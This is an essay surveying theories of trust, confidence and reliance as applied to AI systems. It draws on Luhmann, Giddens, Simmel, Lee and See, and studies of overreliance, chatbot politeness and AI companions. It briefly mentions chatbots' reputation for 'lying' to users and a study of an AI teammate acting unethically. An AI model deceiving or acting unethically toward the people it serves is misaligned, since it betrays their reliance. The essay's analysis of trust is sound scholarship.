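# Trust and confidence in reliance on AI systems

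## What trust, confidence and reliance mean

People now act every day on the output of AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect. A programmer pastes in code that a language model wrote, a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom, and an insurer uses a risk score to help set a premium. Researchers mostly discuss this as a matter of trust, but different fields use the word differently. Sociologists mean a way of coping with an uncertain future. Most philosophers reserve the word for relations between persons, while engineers use it for an operator's attitude towards a machine.

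Two ordinary cases help to separate these meanings. A couple hire a babysitter and leave her alone with their child. They could have stayed at home, and if the evening goes badly they will be angry with her and probably with themselves for choosing her. On the way home they accept a banknote as change from a taxi driver without thinking about it. If the currency collapsed overnight, they would blame the government or the central bank. In both cases they act on an expectation they cannot check. Which of the two does relying on an AI system resemble?

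### Luhmann's distinction

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), distinguishes confidence from trust. Confidence, for Luhmann, is the normal case. People expect that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. They neglect the possibility of disappointment because it is rare, and because they would not know what else to do, since the alternative is permanent uncertainty. Another of Luhmann's examples is a person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon and never considers carrying one.

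In Luhmann's sense, people trust when they choose to act despite knowing that someone else's conduct may disappoint them. A buyer who knows that a used car could turn out to be a "lemon" can still choose to buy it, and parents who know that a babysitter could let them down can still choose to hire one. They could avoid the possible harm by declining, but they would also give up the advantage.

This rests on a distinction between danger and risk. A danger threatens people whatever they decide, whereas a risk is a possible harm that can be attributed to their own decision, however likely or unlikely it is. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with another of Luhmann's examples, the umbrella. Where nobody has umbrellas, rain is a danger. Once umbrellas are on sale, anyone who leaves home without one risks getting wet, because they could have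 decided to carry one. Paaßen and colleagues add that a risk requires knowledge as well as control. A sixteenth-century sailor who had never heard of pirates took no risk of capture by crossing the Atlantic, and neither did a slave forced aboard.

The two attitudes also differ in how people respond to disappointment. People whose confidence fails look for a cause outside themselves, while people whose trust fails have to consider that their own choice was partly the cause, and may regret it. This difference is the most testable part of the essay, since researchers can ask people whom they blame. Luhmann offers no data, and remarks that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory.

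He adds the condition that trust comes into play only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, he argues, the decision is a simple calculation and people would go ahead anyway. Some arithmetic, which he does not give, makes the idea clearer. Let a choice bring a gain *G* if things go well and a loss *L* if they go badly, and let *p* be the chance that they go badly. On average the choice brings a net gain as long as *p* is smaller than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is no larger than the gain, this threshold is at least one half, and any helper who does better than a coin toss is worth having. If the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, the threshold drops to one in a hundred, and parents cannot know whether the risk with a new babysitter is below that. Taken literally, the condition looks too strict, because people do regret bad bargains in which they lost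 less than they stood to win. It still sorts uses of AI quite well. Asking a chatbot to suggest a film hardly calls for trust in Luhmann's sense, whereas asking it for the dose of a drug does.

A relation of confidence may become one of trust once people can avoid it, or see that they can. Elections have this effect on politics to some extent, "at least if your party wins", but trust turns back into confidence when voters conclude that the ballot makes no difference. Money involves both attitudes, since people who take part in an economy have to accept it but can choose whether to save, spend or invest it. A visit to the doctor can involve either, depending on whether the patient sees it as unavoidable dependence on the medical system or as a choice that might go wrong. The distinction therefore depends on how people perceive their situation, and an onlooker cannot always tell which attitude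 they hold.

Luhmann expects trust and confidence to break down differently. People who lose confidence in a system they cannot leave feel alienated and complain, and the system may show no immediate effect. People who lose trust stop acting, for example by putting off early medication or withholding investment. Luhmann mentions wealthy Brazilians who built unneeded apartment blocks for other wealthy Brazilians instead of investing in industry. If the same distinction holds for AI, people who lose trust would use it less, while people who lose confidence would complain but keep using it as before.

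### Choice, and the contrast between persons and systems

Most people would instead distinguish the babysitter from the banknote because one is a person and the other is part of an impersonal system, which works through rules, technology and institutions regardless of who operates it. Social theory often does the same. In *Trust and Confidence*, Morgner (2013) traces the distinction between personal trust and "system trust/confidence" through the work of Luhmann, James Coleman and Anthony Giddens. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues also read Luhmann this way in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025). They describe interpersonal trust as trust in a known individual, and institutional trust as trust in an organisation or in something abstract such as law, money or science. Applying this distinction to AI, they classify a user's trust in a chatbot as interpersonal and trust in the company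 that made it as systemic.

There is some support for this reading in the essay, where Luhmann writes that trust remains vital in interpersonal relations while taking part in the economy or politics "requires confidence, but not trust". But the reason he gives is that nobody can opt out of the economy. Choice does the sorting, and persons and systems line up with it only roughly. Strangers in the street are persons, and people meet them with confidence. An investment depends on an impersonal system, and investors need trust to make it. (Giddens, for his part, objected to giving conscious choice so much weight.)

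Crossing the two contrasts gives four kinds of case.

| | Chosen: trust in Luhmann's sense | Unavoidable: confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person, or something with a personal manner** | Hiring a babysitter. *AI example:* taking up a chatbot as a companion | Walking unarmed among strangers. *AI example:* having to deal with the chatbot on a public office's only helpline |
| **An impersonal system** | Investing savings in one way and not another. *AI example:* accepting code from an optional programming tool | Accepting banknotes as money. *AI example:* receiving a sentence from a judge who consults a risk score |

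The courtroom example comes from Mitja Kara, who imagines a convicted defendant waiting while the judge looks at an algorithm's estimate of the risk to the public. The defendant did not choose the tool and cannot refuse it. In the opposite corner, a lonely person chooses to talk to a companion chatbot, which addresses them as a friend would. Chatbots are in the upper row only because they talk this way, which leaves open whether there is anyone there to trust.

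The same software can also be a risk for some people and a danger for others. Paaßen and colleagues describe a system that scores people's future risk of illness, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or decline cover. The insurer takes a risk because it decided to deploy the system. For its customers, the score is a danger because it is something that happens to them. Following Luhmann, Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is meaningless to expect people on the receiving end to trust the AI, but that they can look critically at the institutions that use it. This conclusion depends on accepting Luhmann's vocabulary, but even without it, asking whether "people" trust a system leaves out which people, and what they were free to do.

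### Reliance, attitude and trustworthiness

Trust and confidence are attitudes, while reliance is a behaviour. To rely on a person, device or system is to act on the assumption that it will do what one expects, whatever one's attitude towards it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later research on AI has drawn on heavily, uses a model from social psychology to explain how attitudes and reliance are related. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

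People can also rely on an AI system without trusting it. bidt, a Bavarian digitalisation research institute, gives an example in *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*. An employee with little experience of advertising learns that the firm needs a promotional video by the next day. The employee has an AI tool generate one in seconds and uploads it to the company's website in the morning. The employee clearly relies on the tool, and the employee's own name is on the result. But the deadline and the lack of skill are enough to explain this reliance, and nothing in the example shows that the employee trusted the tool.

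Surveys and experiments show that people's stated trust in AI can differ from their reliance on it. bidt cites a global study by Gillespie and others which found that AI use had risen since 2022 while reported trust had fallen. Luhmann would predict roughly this pattern when confidence is shaken in something people feel unable to leave, although convenience or curiosity could also explain it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either, so their stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour.

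Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the qualities that would make trust or reliance warranted, whether or not anyone perceives them. Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness because people may be suspicious of a safe and accurate system or impressed by a poor one. Engineers can build actual trustworthiness into a machine, but users form their own impressions of it, often from slight cues. Explaining how a system reached its output might bring the two closer together, though Everett and colleagues call the evidence that explanations increase trust mixed.

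In practice, researchers find these concepts hard to keep apart. Many questionnaires combine questions about whether the respondent trusts a system, which is an attitude, with questions about whether the system is reliable, which is perceived trustworthiness. A reported level of "trust in AI" may refer to either of these, or to how often people followed advice, so it helps to check what each study measured before comparing them.

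### Calibration and overreliance

Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See apply the term to trust, which is an attitude, and define it as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which leads people to misuse the machine. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people leave a useful machine unused, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

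Lee and See use two further terms, resolution and specificity, to describe how trust can go wrong even when it matches a system's capability on average. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large improvement or decline in the machine barely changes how much people trust it. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. Someone who knows that a chatbot summarises well but cites badly, and trusts its summaries more than its citations, has highly specific trust.

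Calibrating trust in a system requires someone to know how good the system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this often fails outside the laboratory. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take with a storm coming. The tool correctly names the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. One could calibrate the hiker's trust against which path was shorter, but nobody could have looked up which path would not end in an injury. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and object to its spread into medicine, law and personal advice. Their objection seems right for decisions in which people are still working out what they want. It has less force where a tool's advice includes checkable statements, because people can rely too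 much or too little on those.

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong and the user could have done better without it. Definitions vary on whether the user must have been able to do better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts every acceptance of incorrect AI advice, and calls the rejection of correct advice under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include handing a task to a system when the user should not have. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour and usually unintended. In their example, a programmer accepts suggested code that has security holes, despite having the information or expertise to act differently.

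Suppose a tool answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts every answer, including the ten wrong ones. If the user would have got four of those ten right unaided, only those four are cases of overreliance in the narrower sense, because the user would have got the other six wrong anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* would not call the user's conduct appropriate, despite the high score, because the user complied without telling good advice from bad. Whether the user acted unreasonably is less clear. Someone who would score 60 alone and cannot spot the tool's errors may have no better policy than to accept every answer.

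### A definition that covers both attitudes

Much of this research also takes its definition of trust from Lee and See, who define it as a person's attitude that some agent will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent may be a person or automation, as long as it acts on the environment on the individual's behalf. Everett and colleagues count this among the most frequently cited definitions of trust in AI.

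Lee and See's definition covers both trust and confidence as Luhmann's essay distinguishes them. It requires uncertainty and vulnerability, which the parents face with the babysitter and the taxi passengers face with the banknote. It applies whether or not the individual considered an alternative, could have refused, or would regret the outcome. A pilot who engages the autopilot and a passenger who has forgotten that there is one can both hold the attitude it describes, but only the pilot has made a decision about the autopilot. This breadth suited Lee and See's review, in which they aimed to connect research on organisations, personal relationships and machines. They also discuss institutional trust, noting that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because of any particular engineer's ability.

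The experiments behind the review cover a narrower range of situations than the definition does. Lee and See describe reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An operator who can do either has a choice, so findings from such studies bear most directly on trust in Luhmann's sense. They may not apply to the defendant in the courtroom, who cannot disengage the system.

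A single definition can also hide differences between relying on a person and relying on a machine. Lee and See report an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. When participants thought the partner was human, their decisions depended on how trustworthy they believed they appeared to others. With the controller this made no difference, and their decisions followed their trust more closely. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as ultimately their own when the partner is a machine. If this is correct, operators who choose to use automation are in the position Luhmann describes, where a failure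 leads people to look back at their own decision.

There are four main views of what relying on AI resembles. One holds that people trust AI much as they trust each other, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) finds that this analogy predominates in research on social robots. Another likens AI to money or aviation, where people trust the system without assessing each component themselves. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) describes this general kind of trust as trust that the system has its own mechanisms for ensuring trustworthiness. Many philosophers hold a third view, that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, involves vulnerability to betrayal, and these philosophers think a machine cannot betray anyone. The fourth view is that AI combines a personal manner with an impersonal system. In *AI and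 Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier warns that people will therefore mistake AIs for friends when they are really services.

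## The view that people trust AI much as they trust other people

Someone who takes a friend's advice usually assumes that the friend knows the subject and means well. On the view that likens AI to a person, people make much the same assumptions about a chatbot, and their trust in it rises and falls for much the same reasons. This is a psychological claim, so it could be true even if philosophers are right that a machine is not a proper object of trust, just as people can fear a harmless spider.

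### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the psychology of trust in AI starts from a model of trust at work that the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing. This willingness depends largely on three judgements about the other person: whether they have the skill (ability), wish the truster well (benevolence) and keep to principles the truster accepts (integrity). For example, an employee who thinks a manager is able and principled but not especially kind might tell that manager about an error in the accounts but not about an illness.

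Lee and See adapted the model for machines, using the categories of performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Performance corresponds closely to ability. Purpose is a looser match for benevolence, because a machine's purpose comes from its designers, whereas a friend's goodwill is the friend's own. Everett and colleagues point out that one questionnaire's items on purpose ask only whether developers designed the system for a specific task. A system designed for a specific task could still serve bad ends.

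Other researchers ask about goodwill directly. One questionnaire in the review by Everett and colleagues includes the statement "I believe that (—) will act in my best interest", with the system's name in the gap. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI by questionnaire. In one of them, older adults rated tools for detecting spam reviews far higher than younger adults did on competence, benevolence and integrity. It is odd to call such a tool benevolent, and some of those respondents may have formed the opinion only when they answered the questionnaire.

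### Politeness to computers

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford began to test whether people apply social rules to machines, a research programme known as "computers are social actors". One of their best-known experiments relied on people's habit of giving kinder answers when an interviewer asks about his own performance than when somebody else asks.

A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. Afterwards the students rated how well adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly" described the session. Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, and ten on an identical one in the next room. The experimenters gave the machine no face or voice and had it call itself "this computer",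 to avoid anything that might suggest a person.

Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered in the next room. The first group's answers also varied less, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies. Reeves and Nass concluded in *The Media Equation* (1996), from this and similar experiments, that people's dealings with computers are "fundamentally social and natural". They argued that human brains evolved when only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, so people respond to social cues automatically, whatever the source. On that account, experience with computers should make no difference.

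Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1990s politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, although the sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the original one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But she also mentions that people today may assume that all computers share data, in which case both groups might have been polite. The scores fit that explanation rather well, since both are close to the "polite" score from the 1990s, but comparing averages across thirty years and two countries is risky.

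Other studies have contradicted the original result. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports that 25 people who used handheld organisers or a smartphone expressed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the reverse of politeness. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than towards people in a task that measures small acts of consideration.

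Defenders of the programme have changed it in response. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that people, technologies and the ways they interact have all changed, so the theory must change too. In the revised version, people gradually learn habits specific to machines instead of applying the ones they use with each other. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* offers a simpler defence, which is that chatbots are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. The point about cues is stronger, since a chatbot can converse, remember and apologise, while a screen of quiz questions cannot. The point about novelty is weaker because chatbots are already an everyday technology for many people.

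Even so, people do not always treat chatbots as they treat each other. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. In 72% of them the user led and the AI assisted, which Shao and colleagues describe as using AI as a tool. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness fades faster over an interaction with AI than over one between people.

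It is unclear how much this matters for trust, since people can be curt with a colleague they trust and polite to a salesman they do not. The politeness experiments show that social habits can extend to machines under some conditions, but they did not measure whether anyone thought the computer meant well.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Better evidence comes from studies that ask people what they think of particular AI systems. Everett and colleagues organise these studies around a distinction between performance trust (judging a system to be reliable and capable) and moral trust (judging it to be ethical and sincere). Moral trust in this sense requires only that people assess the system as if it had morals, whether or not it does.

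A chatbot may be very capable and still deceive its users, and Everett and colleagues think sincerity has become more important now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying". In one study that Aquilino and colleagues review, people whose AI teammate acted unethically then trusted it and the team as a whole less, but they did not lose trust in their human teammate. They held the act against the AI that committed it, much as they would with a person.

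The kind of trust that matters more depends on the system. One meta-analysis in the review found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered, but more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. This is roughly what one would expect if a personal manner leads people to judge a system as they would a person.

A preprint by Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A killer drone has no personal manner, so people who give it a low moral rating are probably thinking about its purpose and who would deploy it. A moral judgement about an AI system therefore need not mean that people see the system as a person.

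Landes, Claessens and Everett tested more directly whether people regard AI as something that can be trusted. In their preprint, participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, but "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" do not. Everett and colleagues take this to suggest that people think AI can have good intentions, as other social agents can. The result is evidence against the idea that ordinary speakers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. But the moon and the number five are easy contrasts, because nobody depends on either to carry out a task. "I trust the brakes" and "I trust the banks" also sound natural, and a speaker can say them without believing that brakes have good intentions. Comparing AI with examples like these would show more about whether people see it as similar to a person or to a dependable thing.

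If trust in AI is an extension of trust in people, those who readily trust other people should also readily trust AI, and to some extent they do. Everett and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.45 in England between people's general readiness to trust others and their readiness to trust automated technology, though another study found weaker links in Germany and Singapore. A correlation of 0.45 means that the two share only about a fifth of their variation. People who are anxious about close relationships also report less trust in AI, which would be surprising if they thought of it only as equipment.

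A small experiment in Colombia offers evidence against this view. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 students whom they would consult in 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. The choices were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, preferring AI on factual matters and humans on social and moral ones. Those who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI. The sample is too small and uniform to support firm conclusions, but it is plausible that some people turn to AI because it is not a person.

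### Companions and advisers

Many people now use AI in roles that friends and relatives normally fill, which is evidence for this view. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Among respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

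Another survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, covered adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Figures for adults depend heavily on the wording of the question. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use of AI at 27% of American adults who are online. The Pew Research Center figures reported in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026) are much lower, with 10% of American adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice (20% of those under 30) and 4% using them for company. A category as broad as "emotional or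 social use" can include many uses that are not friendship.

In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people with an AI companion were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of those in Australia rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup's researchers add that people may expect different things of an AI companion than of a friend, so these ratings are hard to compare with ratings of human friendships. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions do not seem to be mainly for people with nobody else. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show which led to the other.

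These figures show that people use AI as they would a friend, but not necessarily that they trust it as much as one. The finding about confiding is especially ambiguous. Someone who tells a friend a secret risks the friend disapproving or passing it on. If people find a chatbot easier to confide in because they think nobody is there to judge them, they are treating it more like a diary than a friend.

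### Habit or belief

The main objection to this view is that social responses to AI may be habits rather than evidence of interpersonal trust. People thank chatbots, shout at printers and apologise to chairs they have bumped into, without believing that any of these has feelings towards them. Interpersonal trust involves relying on someone's motives, so a person who attributes no goodwill to a chatbot does not trust it as they would trust a friend.

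Research in the "computers are social actors" programme itself supports the objection. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original effects appeared even in people who explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment. Nass and his colleagues saw this as a strength, because it showed how automatic the responses were. They also distinguished their theory from anthropomorphism, which they understood as a conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. Since people can respond socially to computers while denying that computers warrant it, these responses cannot show that people believe in a computer's goodwill.

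The best reply to the objection that people respond to AI by mere reflex is to use evidence from their considered answers. People who are asked in a questionnaire whether an AI system is sincere have time to think, and they can rate it poorly or decline to answer. Many do give a rating, and it helps to predict how much they trust the system, in addition to their view of its performance. People's beliefs about AI also change with what they hear about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to different introductions to language models and found that presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. A mere reflex would not produce considered answers about a machine's mind, although attributing a mind to a machine is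 not the same as believing it means well.

Defenders can also say that ordinary trust requires less than the objectors suppose. People seldom stop to form a belief about a friend's goodwill. They act out of habit with friends too, and the belief becomes apparent only when something goes wrong and they feel let down.

The reply works against the claim that social responses to AI are nothing but habit, but it is weaker on the question of whose goodwill people have in mind. A user who agrees that a chatbot acts in their best interest may mean that the chatbot cares about them, or that the company designed it to be helpful, much as people say a bank looks after its customers. One of the questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list includes the item "The developers are trustworthy" in its measure of trust in automation. An experiment could separate the two meanings by telling half the users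 of a chatbot that a company with a bad reputation had bought it, while keeping its manner and answers the same. If those users' moral trust then collapsed, much of it had probably been trust in the company.

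## The view that relying on AI is like relying on money or aviation

A user who trusts a chatbot because of the company behind it is relying on more than the chatbot. The view that relying on AI is like relying on money or aviation goes further and holds that people rely on a whole arrangement of technology, expertise and rules, and need no opinion about anyone's character to do so. Few people who pay with a banknote, for example, wonder whether the central bank's staff mean well. The theory behind this view comes from sociologists who wrote about money, buildings and professions, so it is easiest to understand by starting with those cases.

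### Simmel on money

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900, in English 1978), the German sociologist Georg Simmel considers what changes when people use money instead of bartering. A farmer who swaps a hen for a pair of shoes has the shoes at once, but if he sells the hen for a coin, he has only a claim on goods that someone not yet known will have to supply. Simmel compares the coin to a bill of exchange that doesn't name who must pay, and says that the economic community as a whole has become a third party to the sale.

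Anyone who accepts the coin therefore gives credit twice. They rely on the government that issued it, because they cannot test the metal during a purchase, and on other people to take it later at the same value. Simmel quotes the inscription on Maltese coins, *non aes sed fides* ("not bronze but faith"). The signs that convince people a coin is good can vary widely. He reports that in some parts of Africa a Maria Theresa thaler (an Austrian silver coin) had to be white and clean to pass as genuine, and in others it had to be greasy and dirty.

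Simmel thinks confidence in money comes largely from past experience, much as a farmer sows a field because it has borne grain in earlier years. He calls this "a weak form of inductive knowledge", which later writers shorten to "weak inductive knowledge". But he thinks it includes a further element, which he finds hard to describe and compares to religious faith. To believe in someone is to feel an assurance about them that particular reasons may support but do not fully explain.

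Simmel offers no test for this further element, but money does seem to depend on more than past experience, though "faith" may be too grand a word for it. A field will bear grain whatever the neighbours believe, whereas money works only while people expect it to. A sceptic could say that a lifetime of successful purchases explains people's trust in money, but those purchases succeeded because sellers expected others to accept the money in turn. Frederiksen links the inductive part of trust to Luhmann's confidence and keeps the faith separate. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens based his own account on the faith.

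### Symbolic tokens and expert systems

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens describes two mechanisms that let people in modern societies deal with each other across great distances without being acquainted. Symbolic tokens are means of exchange that people can pass around regardless of who handles them, and money is his main example. Expert systems are bodies of technical or professional expertise that organise large parts of people's surroundings. (They have nothing to do with the computer programs that AI researchers call expert systems.)

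His examples are deliberately ordinary. He goes upstairs at home without any particular fear, although he knows the structure could in principle collapse. He knows very little about how architects and builders work. He has to rely on their competence, but his faith is mainly in the knowledge they apply, which he cannot thoroughly check. When he drives to the airport, he relies on the design of the car, the roads and the junctions, and on the computers that help control the traffic. He knows driving is dangerous and accepts the risk, but counts on this expertise to keep it small. He then boards a plane, about which he again has only rudimentary technical knowledge.

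Giddens defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, where that confidence expresses faith either in a person's "probity or love" or in the correctness of principles that one does not know. Airline passengers have the second kind of faith, and they can rely on the plane without thinking well of the mechanic. Good intentions still matter indirectly, since a careless mechanic can make a sound design unsafe, and Giddens accepts that trust in persons bears on whether a system works properly.

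Giddens traces this faith partly to experience and partly to school. Children learn science from first principles that seem beyond doubt, and only those who study it for years find out how much scientists dispute. The rest learn to respect technical knowledge in general, including in fields they know nothing about. This respect is mixed with suspicion, as the figure of the mad scientist shows. Encounters with a system's representatives, such as cabin crew, at what Giddens calls access points, can strengthen or damage people's faith in it. Most people make a practical compromise. Someone who objects to fluoride, for example, may drink bottled water, but hardly anyone refuses piped water altogether.

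### Whether trust requires a choice

Giddens agrees with Luhmann that trust, confidence, risk and danger are connected, but rejects the way Luhmann separates them. He treats trust as a type of confidence. He argues that trust is usually a continuous state, and that tying it to occasions when people consciously weigh alternatives is unhelpful. He also denies Luhmann's claim that people who refrain from acting run no risk, because inaction is often risky and everyone faces some risks, such as nuclear war, whether they like it or not.

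The argument about conscious choice partly succeeds. Suppose a programmer compares several coding tools in January, adopts one, and by June accepts its suggestions without thinking. If trust in Luhmann's sense requires the programmer to have the alternatives in mind, it has lapsed by June. But if the tool then lets through a serious bug, the programmer may well regret adopting it. Regret is possible because the programmer could have chosen differently, even if they no longer think about the choice. Giddens is right that trust can outlast deliberation, but the example also supports Luhmann's belief that having had a choice makes a difference.

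The argument about inaction is weaker because Luhmann ties risk to decisions. Declining an operation is a decision, so a patient who declines one runs a risk by his definition, whatever Luhmann says about refraining from action. In his terms, nuclear war is a danger rather than a risk, at least for people who have no say in it.

The drawback of Giddens's definition is that, unlike Luhmann's, it doesn't predict whom people will blame. Giddens sorts cases by what people have faith in, while Luhmann sorts them by whether people could have avoided the situation. Both distinctions are useful, and neither replaces the other. What Giddens calls trust in a house or an aircraft is mostly confidence in Luhmann's terms.

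### Institutions and their guardians

The American sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how such expectations arise between strangers in a 1986 history of the United States economy from 1840 to 1920. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, summarises her three ways of producing trust. A shopkeeper might accept a late payment because the customer has always paid before (process-based trust), because the two come from the same ethnic group or family background (characteristic-based trust), or because the customer offers a cheque from a recognised bank (institution-based trust). As migration and long-distance trade brought more strangers together, personal experience could cover fewer exchanges, and people had to rely more on institutions. Möllering stresses that institutions in Zucker's account are mainly sources of shared expectations,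 and only secondarily enforcers. For example, a patient and an unfamiliar doctor can deal with each other because both know what a consultation involves.

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) is less reassuring about where this leads. Shapiro uses "impersonal trust" for cases where people depend on agents they do not know and cannot instruct, supervise or judge. In a single day someone may depend on the plant that purifies the water for their coffee, the company that makes their breakfast cereal and the manufacturer of their sleeping pills. Nobody could negotiate a contract with each of them. Contracts also require knowledge that people often lack, which is why they needed an agent in the first place. A driver can require a mechanic to hand over the old parts, but may not know whether they were worn out.

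Societies therefore set up what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors and insurers. But the guardians are agents too. They know more than the people they protect, work out of sight and can lie, take bribes or overlook misconduct. Shapiro gives the example of bond-rating firms. Investors use the ratings to judge how safe a bond is, but the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the ratings. The president of one firm that charged investors worried that its competitors were "getting paid by the people they grade". Two decades later, leading agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008.

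Anyone appointed to watch the guardians must also be trusted. Shapiro concludes that this can become a spiral, in which people respond to each failure by trusting yet another guardian and end up less satisfied. Overlapping guardians sometimes catch each other's mistakes, but one failure can also cause others.

Luhmann did not think that such a regress would occur, because people who rely on a system need to trust only that its controls work. Möllering gives a better answer. He argues that the regress starts only if people meet every doubt with another control, and that in practice they stop at some point, satisfied that the system seems to work. This explains why Shapiro's regress does not prevent people from relying on systems, but it does not show that they stop in the right place, since investors before 2008 were also satisfied that the financial system worked.

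### Blockchain as a "confidence machine"

Some engineers have tried to avoid the regress by building blockchains, which are meant to need no guardians. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and check against fixed rules. The best-known one records payments in the digital currency Bitcoin. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed in 2008 to rely on "cryptographic proof instead of trust". *Trust in blockchain-based systems* quotes this phrase in discussing whether the technology can replace banks.

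De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, argue that blockchain technology does produce confidence. Anyone who understands Bitcoin's published code can predict how many new bitcoins the network will create and how often. Anyone can keep a copy of the transaction record and check it. The system also pays miners, who run the computers that add transactions to it, for following the rules. A user can therefore expect a payment to go through without knowing any of the people involved.

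But people still run and amend the rules. Core developers decide which changes to the code to accept, regulators can help or hinder a network, and miners can act together. In September 2019 the three largest groups of Bitcoin miners controlled nearly half of the network's computing power. In 2013 the network split because two versions of the software were incompatible, and the largest groups of miners ended the split by agreeing to go back to the older version. De Filippi and colleagues describe this as in effect a "51% attack", in which those with most of the computing power override everyone else. The miners used their power to repair the network, but users had depended on their good intentions without realising it.

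New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men* describes a similar case on Ethereum, another blockchain. After a hacker attacked TheDAO, an investment fund that ran on it, participants had to trust the core developers to deal with the consequences. In *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers extend the argument to the web in general. They argue that each new technology moves the need for trust somewhere else, and that confidence in an online platform depends on trust in its operator. This is Shapiro's regress again, but the last guardians are harder to see because the system looks automatic.

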